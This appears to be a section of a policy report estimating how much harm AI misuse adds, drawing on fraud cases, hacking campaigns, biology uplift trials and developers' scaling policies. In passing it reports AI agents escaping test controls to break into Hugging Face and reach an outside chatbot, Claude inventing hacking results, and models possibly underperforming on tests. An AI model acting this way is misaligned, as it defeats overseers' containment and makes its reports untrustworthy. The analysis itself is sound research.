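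In Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*, Chainalysis says its figures suggest "higher operational efficiency and potentially broader victim reach". The Next Web concludes, less cautiously, that scammers who use AI defraud a larger share of the people they reach than those who don't. But nobody knows how many people either group approached. The AI users received nine times as many transfers but only 4.5 times as much money, so if both groups operated for equally long, the AI users' average transfer was about half as large.

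Researchers could make a better comparison by using blockchain records to track each gang's takings before and after it first bought AI tools, and comparing the change with that of similar gangs that hadn't bought any yet. This would cancel out permanent differences between large and small gangs, though gangs might still buy tools just when they are expanding for other reasons.

### What OpenAI's scam cases contain about victims

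OpenAI's two scam cases from February 2026 show that a developer may hold more data on victims than it publishes. In "Date Bait", the daily reports with "kill" values also listed each victim's status and assigned staff, and gang members asked ChatGPT to help analyse their accounts. A developer could publish the total of such figures as the gang's own claim, without naming any victim.

The published figures allow only a very rough calculation. OpenAI writes that the gang was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. If that means 100 to 900 people, and the gang's unverified claim of "thousands of dollars a day" means $2,000 to $9,000, the average victim lost between $67 and $2,700 a month. One published letter is a demand for 20.5 million rupiah from a victim. OpenAI's caption converts this to $12,000, which appears to be ten times too high, since the sum is about $1,200 at roughly 17,000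 rupiah to the dollar.

The other case, "False Witness", involves the gang that posed as lawyers recovering money for scam victims. The gang asked for a 15% "service fee" in advance and told people to pay in cryptocurrency and send screenshots as proof. If the gang's messages included wallet addresses, an outside firm could check how much money arrived.

Official statistics on recovery scams are imprecise. The FBI recorded $1.4 billion in losses from these scams in 2025, but warns that the total may include what victims lost in the original scam. If someone lost $100,000 to a fake investment and then $5,000 to a fake lawyer, the FBI could count the full $105,000 as a recovery scam loss.

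### An estimate for the dating-app network

The dating-app studio that Anthropic reported in September is a harder case because there is no figure for money. In two weeks of April 2026, its 4,700 or more AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or about 94 messages per person. Those people were mostly or entirely in the United States. Users saw roughly three AI profiles for each real one, and the real profiles belonged to hired workers. According to Anthropic, matching and messaging used up a quota that users could refill by buying coins in the app.

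The money they lost is

realised harm = people × share who paid × average payment

Only the first number is known, and it is a minimum. The table uses assumptions for the other two.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the two weeks | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Share who paid | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Average payment in the two weeks | $10 | $40 | $200 |
| Realised harm | $2,500 | $50,000 | $1 million |

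The estimates differ by a factor of 400. The studio's costs give some reason to doubt the lowest one. If each AI message cost half a cent, the studio spent about $11,800 on Claude over the fortnight, and it also had to pay its workers. It probably wouldn't have run more than 20 apps at a loss for long, although it used resellers and may have paid much less for Claude.

Using an average loss from official statistics would be worse than assuming a figure. The FBI's average romance-fraud loss of $40,100 would make the middle estimate $50 million, but that average leaves out most people who waste $40 on coins, because they rarely file a complaint with the FBI. The estimate also leaves out non-financial harm. Some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress, and Claude stayed in character.

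One way to estimate how much of this harm is attributable to AI is to calculate the labor the studio would have needed without it. At 60 messages an hour, 2.36 million messages would take about 39,000 hours, which would require about 490 people working full time for the two weeks. At $3 an hour, their wages would total $118,000.

In the middle estimate, the studio took only $50,000, so it couldn't have afforded these workers. It might have run a smaller network with the real people it already had. If those people brought in a quarter of its income, matching their share of its profiles, AI was responsible for the other $37,500. In the high estimate, the studio could have paid all 490 workers and still kept about $880,000. Much of the harm might then have happened without AI, if the studio could have found the staff. So AI's share of the harm is probably largest if the scam was barely profitable.

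Gressel and colleagues' interviewees said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for AI models through an API, so a scam compound that already controls such workers could replace the messages for less money. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that this studio controlled trafficked workers.

### How much the ban averted

The harm the ban averted depends on how quickly the studio recovered. Suppose the ban stopped the three quarters of income that came from AI personas, while the real people carried on. The studio connects another company's model after one week in a quick recovery and after 13 weeks in a slow one.

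| Realised harm per fortnight | Averted, quick recovery | Averted, slow recovery |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | About $900 | About $12,000 |
| $50,000 | About $19,000 | About $244,000 |
| $1 million | $375,000 | About $4.9 million |

The studio rotated its access to Claude through resellers and throwaway accounts, and already used other companies' models, so it was well prepared for a ban. But Anthropic also gave its findings to other AI companies and passed details of the apps to Apple and Google. If Apple and Google removed the apps from their stores, a new chatbot would have been of little use until the studio had rebuilt its audience. Anthropic doesn't mention whether the apps were removed.

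The full range is $900 to $4.9 million. Uncertainty about recovery contributes a factor of 13 and uncertainty about what users paid a factor of 400, so payment data would narrow the range far more than better forecasts of the studio's behaviour.

### Figures that would narrow the range most

The most useful figure would be the apps' total takings for each week before and after the ban. Apple and Google could supply only part of this, because the studio had built a hidden browser into its apps that could send payments to outside processors. Those processors would need to supply data too. A total accurate to within 20% would narrow the range for realised harm from a factor of 400 to a factor of 1.5. Takings after the ban would also show how fast the studio recovered, though a fall in takings could have other causes, such as an app's removal.

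Anthropic could publish the second figure itself, which is how long the network used Claude and how many different people it talked to in that time. The count of 25,000 people covers only two weeks. If the network ran at the same rate for a year, the middle estimate of realised harm would rise from $50,000 to $1.3 million.

A third figure would be the number of users who spent more than, say, $1,000. A total of $50,000 could be 1,250 people who each lost $40 or ten who each lost $5,000, and most people would consider the second worse. Payment firms could release all of these figures as totals, as British banks already do through UK Finance, without identifying any customer.

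## Evidence from cyberattacks and biological research

In hacking and biology, the harm done so far is a poor guide to how serious a case was. Banks eventually count their losses from fraud, but a government may not learn for years that a spy has copied its files, and even then it can't easily put a price on them. Successful, sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no harm to measure. Estimates in these fields therefore rely on models of what attackers could do and on trials in which some people get AI and others don't.

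### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state and later gave its maximum risk score. The hackers used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

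Some security researchers doubted that the campaign was as new or as autonomous as this suggests. Anthropic had not published technical traces that other defenders could use to check its account, the hackers relied mostly on widely available tools, and few of their attacks worked. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work.

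Even if the 80% to 90% figure is right, it measures AI's share of the work, not its share of the harm. Suppose the hackers breached three of the 30 organisations, and AI saved them 80% to 90% of the hours. Without AI, the same staff would have had time for only three to six targets. If they had chosen those targets carefully and breached half of them, they would have averaged 1.5 to three breaches, so AI added at most 1.5. If they had breached only one in ten, AI added about 2.5. A government could also have assigned more staff, in which case AI saved it money but added no victims.

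The number of hours saved is uncertain. A model can issue thousands of commands while a person spends a day choosing the next target, so the model's share of the steps in an attack may be very different from its share of the labour.

### Whether the hackers of 2026 needed AI

Anthropic argues that the approach it saw in that campaign has since spread to every type of attacker it investigates. The table lists four of its September 2026 cases, with the evidence of what the same people could have done without AI.

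| Attackers | Scale of the operation | Evidence about their abilities without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted | Apparent links to Midnight Blizzard, a state hacking group that long predates these tools |
| Affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters | Data on roughly 200 customers of one software company, among other thefts | The collective was already known for large data thefts |
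| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha | About 50 organisations targeted | Two members were undergraduates, one with an internship at a security company |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets | No earlier record described |

Anthropic's main evidence is that campaigns like these used to require teams. That shows how much labour AI replaced, but it doesn't show that the attackers needed AI, because some could have found people to do the work. A Russian intelligence service can hire more hackers, and a criminal collective can recruit them with a share of the proceeds. The hacktivist, who worked alone and apparently for political reasons, is the most plausible example of an attacker who couldn't have assembled a team.

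The hacktivist's case provides some direct evidence, because the new WordPress attack that the hacker developed with Claude worked on at least four websites. If those sites belonged to four of the 14 organisations and the hacker had no other way in, AI helped cause at least four break-ins. The hacker might still have written the same attack without Claude, but more slowly. Anthropic also writes that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique, which suggests that AI mostly supplied labour rather than knowledge that no human hacker had.

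Anthropic reports that the ShinyHunters affiliates often may not have understood the systems they had accessed and left the details to the model. This is evidence that those individuals depended on AI, although a more skilled member of the collective might have done the same work.

Chat logs could provide better evidence of whether a hacker needed Claude. A hacker who regularly corrects Claude's mistakes probably has the skill to work without it, while one who pastes in one error message after another and waits for a fix probably doesn't. Because the hacktivist worked through stolen access keys, investigators could also check whether progress stopped whenever they had no working key. Anthropic doesn't report either kind of evidence.

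A large number of attempts is weaker evidence of added harm than it seems. The Russian-speaking criminal group that failed to reach an unreleased Claude model attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, a pace that would be hard to match by hand. AI clearly increased the number of attempts, but whether it added much harm depends on what the group did with the keys and data it stole.

### Attempts, success rates and losses

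Risk models estimate how much harm AI adds across all attackers, which doesn't require knowing what each attacker could have done without it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides cybercrime into ten types and estimates the yearly harm from each by multiplying the number of attempts, the success rate and the loss per success, as in the earlier formula for a single hacking campaign. It then estimates how many attempts AI would add and how often those would succeed. The table shows the paper's estimates for ransomware attacks and network takeovers at large companies, assuming public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

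| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Attempts a year without AI | 50,000 |
| Success rate without AI | 50% |
| Loss per success | $4 million |
| *Yearly harm without AI* | *$100 billion* |
| Attempts that AI adds | 10%, or 5,000 |
| Success rate of the added attempts | 60% |
| *Yearly harm from the added attempts* | *$12 billion* |

The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten runs. With only ten runs, the true rate in the same test could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, which would put the added harm between about $5 billion and $18 billion. The other numbers are assumptions that the researchers describe as illustrative and warn against using for release decisions without independent checks.

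The calculation also assumes that AI does not change existing attacks. If AI also raised the success rate of the original 50,000 attempts from 50% to 60%, there would be 5,000 more successes and $20 billion more harm. This would raise the total added harm for this type of attack from $12 billion to $32 billion.

Across all ten types, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year. This total depends on the baseline, which is $500 billion of global cybercrime without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues show what happens at each end of that interval:

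| Who can use the model | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |

The table is less of a test than it seems, because Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for the ten types to add up to the baseline, and AI's contribution in the second row is always 13.6% of the baseline. A real test would also vary the number of attempts AI adds. There is hardly any evidence for that number, and if it were half as large, every figure in the table would halve.

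Most of the $67.9 billion also has little to do with how capable the new model is. About 73% comes from phishing, scams and other common attacks. The total would still be $49.9 billion if the model had failed all ten runs on the simulated network. The step from such a model to Mythos Preview therefore adds only $18 billion, which is the relevant figure for marginal risk.

The model also leaves out defenders, who can use AI to filter phishing and repair flaws. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if AI defences cancelled 75% of the added harm from common attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. They think defensive AI is most mature against those attacks, so the true figure could be well below their main estimate.

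### A model built from the steps of an attack

The French organisation SaferAI developed the more detailed method mentioned earlier, in which analysts estimate each step of an attack without AI and then with it. Its researchers combine estimates from panels of human experts and from language models acting as experts, then multiply the chances of completing each step given the earlier ones. They repeat this calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, which gives a range of possible harms instead of a single number.

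Anterola and colleagues borrowed SaferAI's probabilities for a ransomware attack on a smaller company and multiplied them:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.084

This is a success rate of 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% from the simulated network. Using it reduces the ransomware line from $12 billion to $1.7 billion. The two rates describe different attacks, and the SaferAI experts were thinking of real companies with people defending them, so neither is simply wrong. Anterola and colleagues treat the gap as an open question.

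Both models give single estimates, but the results can vary widely with the inputs. If AI adds between 3% and 30% more ransomware attempts, and between 8.4% and 60% of those succeed, the added harm is between about $0.5 billion and $36 billion. Both models are therefore more useful for identifying which inputs matter than for producing a figure to act on.

The step-by-step method is even less useful in biology. For cybercrime, researchers can check an estimate against victims' reports and tests on simulated networks. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues give the formula but decline to estimate its values. They point out that none of the three inputs can be observed, because there have been almost no sophisticated attempts in recent years.

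Many biologists believe that AI mainly helps with information, while the hard part is the physical work. Under the formula, this is reassuring only if very few people try. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of forming a sound plan and a 0.1% chance of carrying it out. If AI made the plan certain to be sound, the overall chance of success would double, from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000. It would still be small, but a developer with millions of users might care a great deal about the doubling.

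### Randomised trials with novices

Uplift trials measure the difference AI makes, whereas the models rely on assumptions about it. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI, so any difference in results too large to be due to chance is the effect of AI.

Early trials asked people to write plans or answer questions. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two of them. An OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit. An exercise by the research institute RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without AI.

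*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. One group of 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety filters, while the other 76 people had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

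With only nine successes, the 95% interval is wide, ranging from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

After the trial, they therefore combined the results of all the tasks, which gave a more precise estimate. AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. AI users also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more participants completed the step with AI than without it. If the central estimate is right, at least 30% of the AI users' successes on a typical task needed AI. That minimum would be 62% at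 the upper end of the interval and zero at the lower end.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

AI made a much larger difference to biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests with expert results, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet.

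Both studies used models from mid-2025, so newer models can't explain the difference in their results. The tasks are a more likely explanation, since one study tested answers and the other tested work at a laboratory bench. The designs also differed, because ten of the 57 people in the computer study alternated between having AI and not having it and so weren't randomly assigned.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often outperformed novices who used them. The novices therefore got less from the models than they could have, and people who learn to rely on the models' answers may gain more in future.

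### How a trial's definition of uplift affects its result

In July 2026 Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, from Amazon and the research company Nemesys Insights, published a much larger study of written plans, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They had 527 non-experts plan imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some had only the internet, some had an unreleased AI model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The study found "material uplift" only for radiological weapons.

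The biological result is less reassuring than it sounds because of how Gupta and colleagues defined material uplift. They required the model to produce a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of a rating's range, for both new and revised plans. On a scale from 0% to 100%, that is at least ten percentage points. But by the lower of the experts' average ratings, the AI-assisted biological plans had only a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, so AI could not have raised that rating by ten points even if the chance without it had been zero.

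The study could still have detected uplift in other ratings, such as the accuracy of each stage of a plan, but found none in biology that met the standard. For rare catastrophes, however, a threshold based on relative risk would be more informative. If the chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, the increase is only two percentage points, but the same number of attempts would lead to five times as many expected catastrophes.

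Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' ratings are predictions. The developer's own staff helped design the study, though it did find a problem. Gupta and colleagues report that the developer added safeguards for radiological weapons and that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

A trial can also measure marginal risk directly by giving the comparison group another AI model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 novices that compared its open-weight model, Beam, with Kimi K3 and found no statistically significant difference. Kimi K3 is a sensible baseline for an open-weight model, but 20 people are far too few to show that two models are equally dangerous. If ten people had used each model and nobody had succeeded with Kimi K3, at least five would have had to succeed with Beam for the difference to be significant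 in a standard two-sided test.

### Judging one researcher's conversations

Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher got mainly clerical help after its investigators read several weeks of conversations. They had no comparison group and relied partly on what they already knew about the limits of the two models involved, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The conclusion fits the laboratory trial, in which Sonnet 4 was one of the available models. But the trial's volunteers were novices, while the bird flu researcher was a working scientist who probably had access to virus samples. AI might help such a person less, because they already know much of what a chatbot could explain, or more, because they are better at spotting wrong answers and have the equipment to act on right ones. A trial of novices can't show which effect is larger.

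Clerical help can matter too. If Claude saved the researcher five hours out of every 40 on a project that would otherwise have taken two years, the project would finish three months early. Whether that changes the risk depends on what the researcher does with the results, which Anthropic can't see.

Trials with more skilled participants are rarer. Anterola and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's scores on written laboratory protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97. The second result was just below the factor of two that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning level. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the factors were published without uncertainty intervals, so the rise and the dip may both be due to chance. A model that recognises a test may also deliberately underperform,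 which would make it look safer than it is.

Another case in Anthropic's report shows why a judgement about older models doesn't apply to newer ones. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, and Anthropic's filters didn't block the request. This was arguably more than clerical help, although a grant application is still far from a weapon.

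### How quickly the results go out of date

Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. By then the developers had released stronger models, but the result applied to people using the older ones.

The pace is easiest to measure in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

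In June 2026 Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about 15 hacking tests and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The tests mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws, and the evidence that Mythos Preview had also improved at finding them was less clear. For exploitation, a developer that had used the old trend to schedule its next trial for the following January would have been too late.

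In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April. An estimate based on the summer's models would therefore have been badly out of date by the end of the year.

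The conditions of the test still matter. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. In September the security company Irregular had also tested GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Tests of the same model gave rather different results within three months, so a change in results does not always mean a change in what AI can do.

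A trial's finding that AI doesn't help may no longer hold once a stronger model appears, while a finding that AI helps a lot usually lasts longer because people can keep using the same model or an equally good one.

Repeating an eight-week laboratory trial for every new model would be too slow and expensive. Researchers could instead repeat the computer tests for each model and run a laboratory trial only when the results jump. With mid-2025 models, a fourfold gain in accuracy on the computer tests accompanied a roughly 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory. That is one pair of results from two different groups of people, so researchers cannot yet predict what laboratory gain would accompany an eightfold gain on the computer tests. A second laboratory trial with current models would be the most direct way to find out.

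## How company policies and laws use incident severity now

Several large AI developers have scaling policies, which are published rules that tie safeguards and decisions on training and release to a model's dangers. Most of these rules depend on what a model could do rather than what people have done with it so far, so capability tests and uplift trials have a formal role that misuse reports mostly lack. A misuse incident can affect a decision if its harm passed a stated level, or if it is evidence that a model is more dangerous, or its safeguards weaker, than the developer believed. Very few reported incidents come close to the stated levels, so in practice incidents matter mainly as evidence.

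### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Ordinary fraud, harassment and hacking fall under the company's Usage Policy, the rules that customers accept. Two of the scaling policy's four capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage their developers, and one concerns AI that automates research. None is specifically about hacking or persuasion, although Anthropic can add other threats to its assessments.

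Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons has an explicit baseline. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to develop and deploy a weapon that might do as much damage as COVID-19, and the team would "otherwise" have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". Anthropic therefore can't cite the help a rival's current model would have given the team as a reason that a new Claude model stays below the threshold, even if that help would have been just as great.

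Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Misuse incidents can enter these reports as evidence. The case of the virology platform behind the chikungunya request, for example, gives Anthropic some evidence of how well its filters work and how quickly a banned customer can return. But the policy doesn't name any kind of misuse incident that must change a decision. Anthropic has to publish extra analysis between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, but not after a serious incident, so six months could pass before a case appears in a Risk Report. Anthropic can still act sooner, and in its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) notes that it is free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate.

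The policy's treatment of marginal risk changed in February 2026. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pausing if its safeguards weren't ready for the next level of capability. Anthropic now argues that it can't promise to keep risks acceptable regardless of what its rivals do, because if careful developers stopped and others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

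Anthropic can therefore defend a release partly on the grounds that other developers' models pose much of the same risk. If it does, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report. When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

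These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to use a small marginal share as an excuse. They govern who decides and what the company discloses, but they don't set a level of absolute risk at which it must stop.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm more specifically, as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The capabilities it currently tracks this way are in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

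An outcome is net new if nobody could achieve it without advanced AI, for example with only the tools available in 2021. The test considers scale, cost and the kind of offender, so an old crime can count as net new if AI makes it far cheaper. The 2021 baseline excludes modern chatbots, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while Anthropic's 2023 baseline includes the early ones. The difference between the two baselines may be small in biology, where OpenAI's evaluation found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit.

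The dating-app network that Anthropic found arguably passes the net-new test, because the studio couldn't have run the same network at the same cost in 2021. By the earlier estimates, paying people to write its messages would have cost about ten times as much as using Claude. But the network fails on severity, because even the highest estimate of users' losses was only $1 million for the two weeks. Since the severity criterion alone excludes fraud like this, a better estimate of what AI added wouldn't change the result.

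A misuse incident can still affect OpenAI's decisions by casting doubt on a safeguard. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it has to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. For example, OpenAI may rely on the claim that its monitors catch malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. Testing that claim against an incident requires knowing how long the operation ran before the ban and how much harm it did in that time. OpenAI's published account of the "Date Bait" scam doesn't include either figure.

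A lack of incidents is not enough to show that a model is safe. OpenAI calls past experience an important source of information about existing risks, but says that net-new risks may require significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

### When a rival releases a riskier model

OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

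Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of attempts to misuse a hacking model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 60%. Attackers who can switch freely will use the rival's model. OpenAI could then let its own rate fall to 80% without adding much to the total risk, but not to 60%, because the clause requires its protections to stay stronger than the rival's. If the rival later weakened its filters to 30%, OpenAI's lower limit would fall too, so the developer with the weakest protections still determines how far OpenAI can go. The clause would constrain OpenAI even less if the rival's model were open-weight, because users could remove its safeguards and almost any filter would then be more protective.

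In handling marginal risk, OpenAI limits how far it can lower its safeguards, while Anthropic mainly requires disclosure and approval from more people. Evidence that banned users moved to a rival's model could support a case for weaker safeguards under either policy. It could also show that the whole industry has a problem, so it matters that both companies have to disclose their reasoning.

### How the policies treat persuasion

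OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion among other risks. A model reached the highest persuasion threshold if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in the April 2025 version, explaining that persuasion risks didn't fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It now handles them through its usage rules and its investigations of influence operations.

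In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this argument "entirely unpersuasive", because the need for a wider response doesn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility. He had also used o3, an OpenAI model, to assess the change, and its response recommended bringing persuasion back, at least as a subject for research.

The evidence on influence operations gives OpenAI's decision some support. The Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 had no measurable effect on votes, and eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot barely changed people's opinions. But the decision also follows from measuring severe harm in deaths, injuries and dollars. An operation that changed the result of a national election could be among the worst misuse incidents ever, yet there would be no agreed figure for its harm in any of those units.

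Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025 by adding a manipulation threshold to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The threshold covers models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The word "additional" makes this a test of what AI adds. The framework's threshold gives no figure for "severe", and it concerns people's interactions with the model. A chatbot that talked thousands of voters out of voting might cross it, but a model that filled 70 fake news sites with articles probably wouldn't, because the readers never talk to the model.

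OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, again covers manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has set no levels of manipulation risk like those it uses for hacking and weapons. It believes monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. If so, its main evidence about this risk will be the influence operations that investigators catch, and the framework doesn't specify how much of that evidence would be enough for OpenAI to restrict a model.

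### How OpenAI sorts incidents

The same framework outlines what happens when OpenAI learns of a possible safety incident, whether from its own monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether the event qualifies as an incident and how severe it is. They then investigate its root cause, scope and impact, and check whether any law requires a report. The framework doesn't list OpenAI's severity levels, and its steps don't include estimating what would have happened without the model.

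The framework also sorts models into tiers by hacking ability. Tier 1 includes material help with attacks that use known methods, even in coordinated campaigns against several organisations. Tier 2 covers models that remove bottlenecks for small groups, such as by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. If the French-speaking hacktivist had used an OpenAI model, a list of 42 targets would have been compatible with Tier 1, while the new attack on WordPress would have been better evidence for Tier 2. A technical detail can therefore affect a model's rating more than the number of victims does.

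OpenAI also has to document the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks might no longer hold. A misuse incident could be one of those conditions, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to include misuse incidents.

### The incidents that changed decisions in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI changed its training plans because of an incident that didn't involve people misusing its models. In July some of its AI agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Separately, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that tests could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level for hacking. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security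 controls.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both developments as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the "Critical" rating.

A smaller incident later that month led to another pause. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two more barriers. The account mentions no victim, but OpenAI treated the incident as a warning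 and lost about 11 days of work on those models. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now investigates any failure of its safeguards, whether or not it caused real harm.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic found evidence that its models had also broken into real systems during tests.

It makes sense that these cases affected training more than misuse reports do. When a model escapes during training, the developer can pause training and fix the environment. Pausing the next model wouldn't help the victims of a scammer who uses a model that is already public, so the obvious responses are to ban the scammer and improve the filter. But a misuse incident could reveal an ability that the next model is likely to have in a stronger form, and neither company's policy explains when this should delay that model's training.

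Axios reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version appears to be current. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new training practices as still in progress.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. One kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The law sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident to which a model materially contributed. The model must also have done one of the following:

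- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- evaded the control of its developer or user
- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as theft or extortion, without meaningful human oversight.

The last condition excludes most known misuse, because people usually direct it. The "Date Bait" scam, for example, would probably fall outside the definition even if the gang had stolen $1 billion, because the gang's staff were running it.

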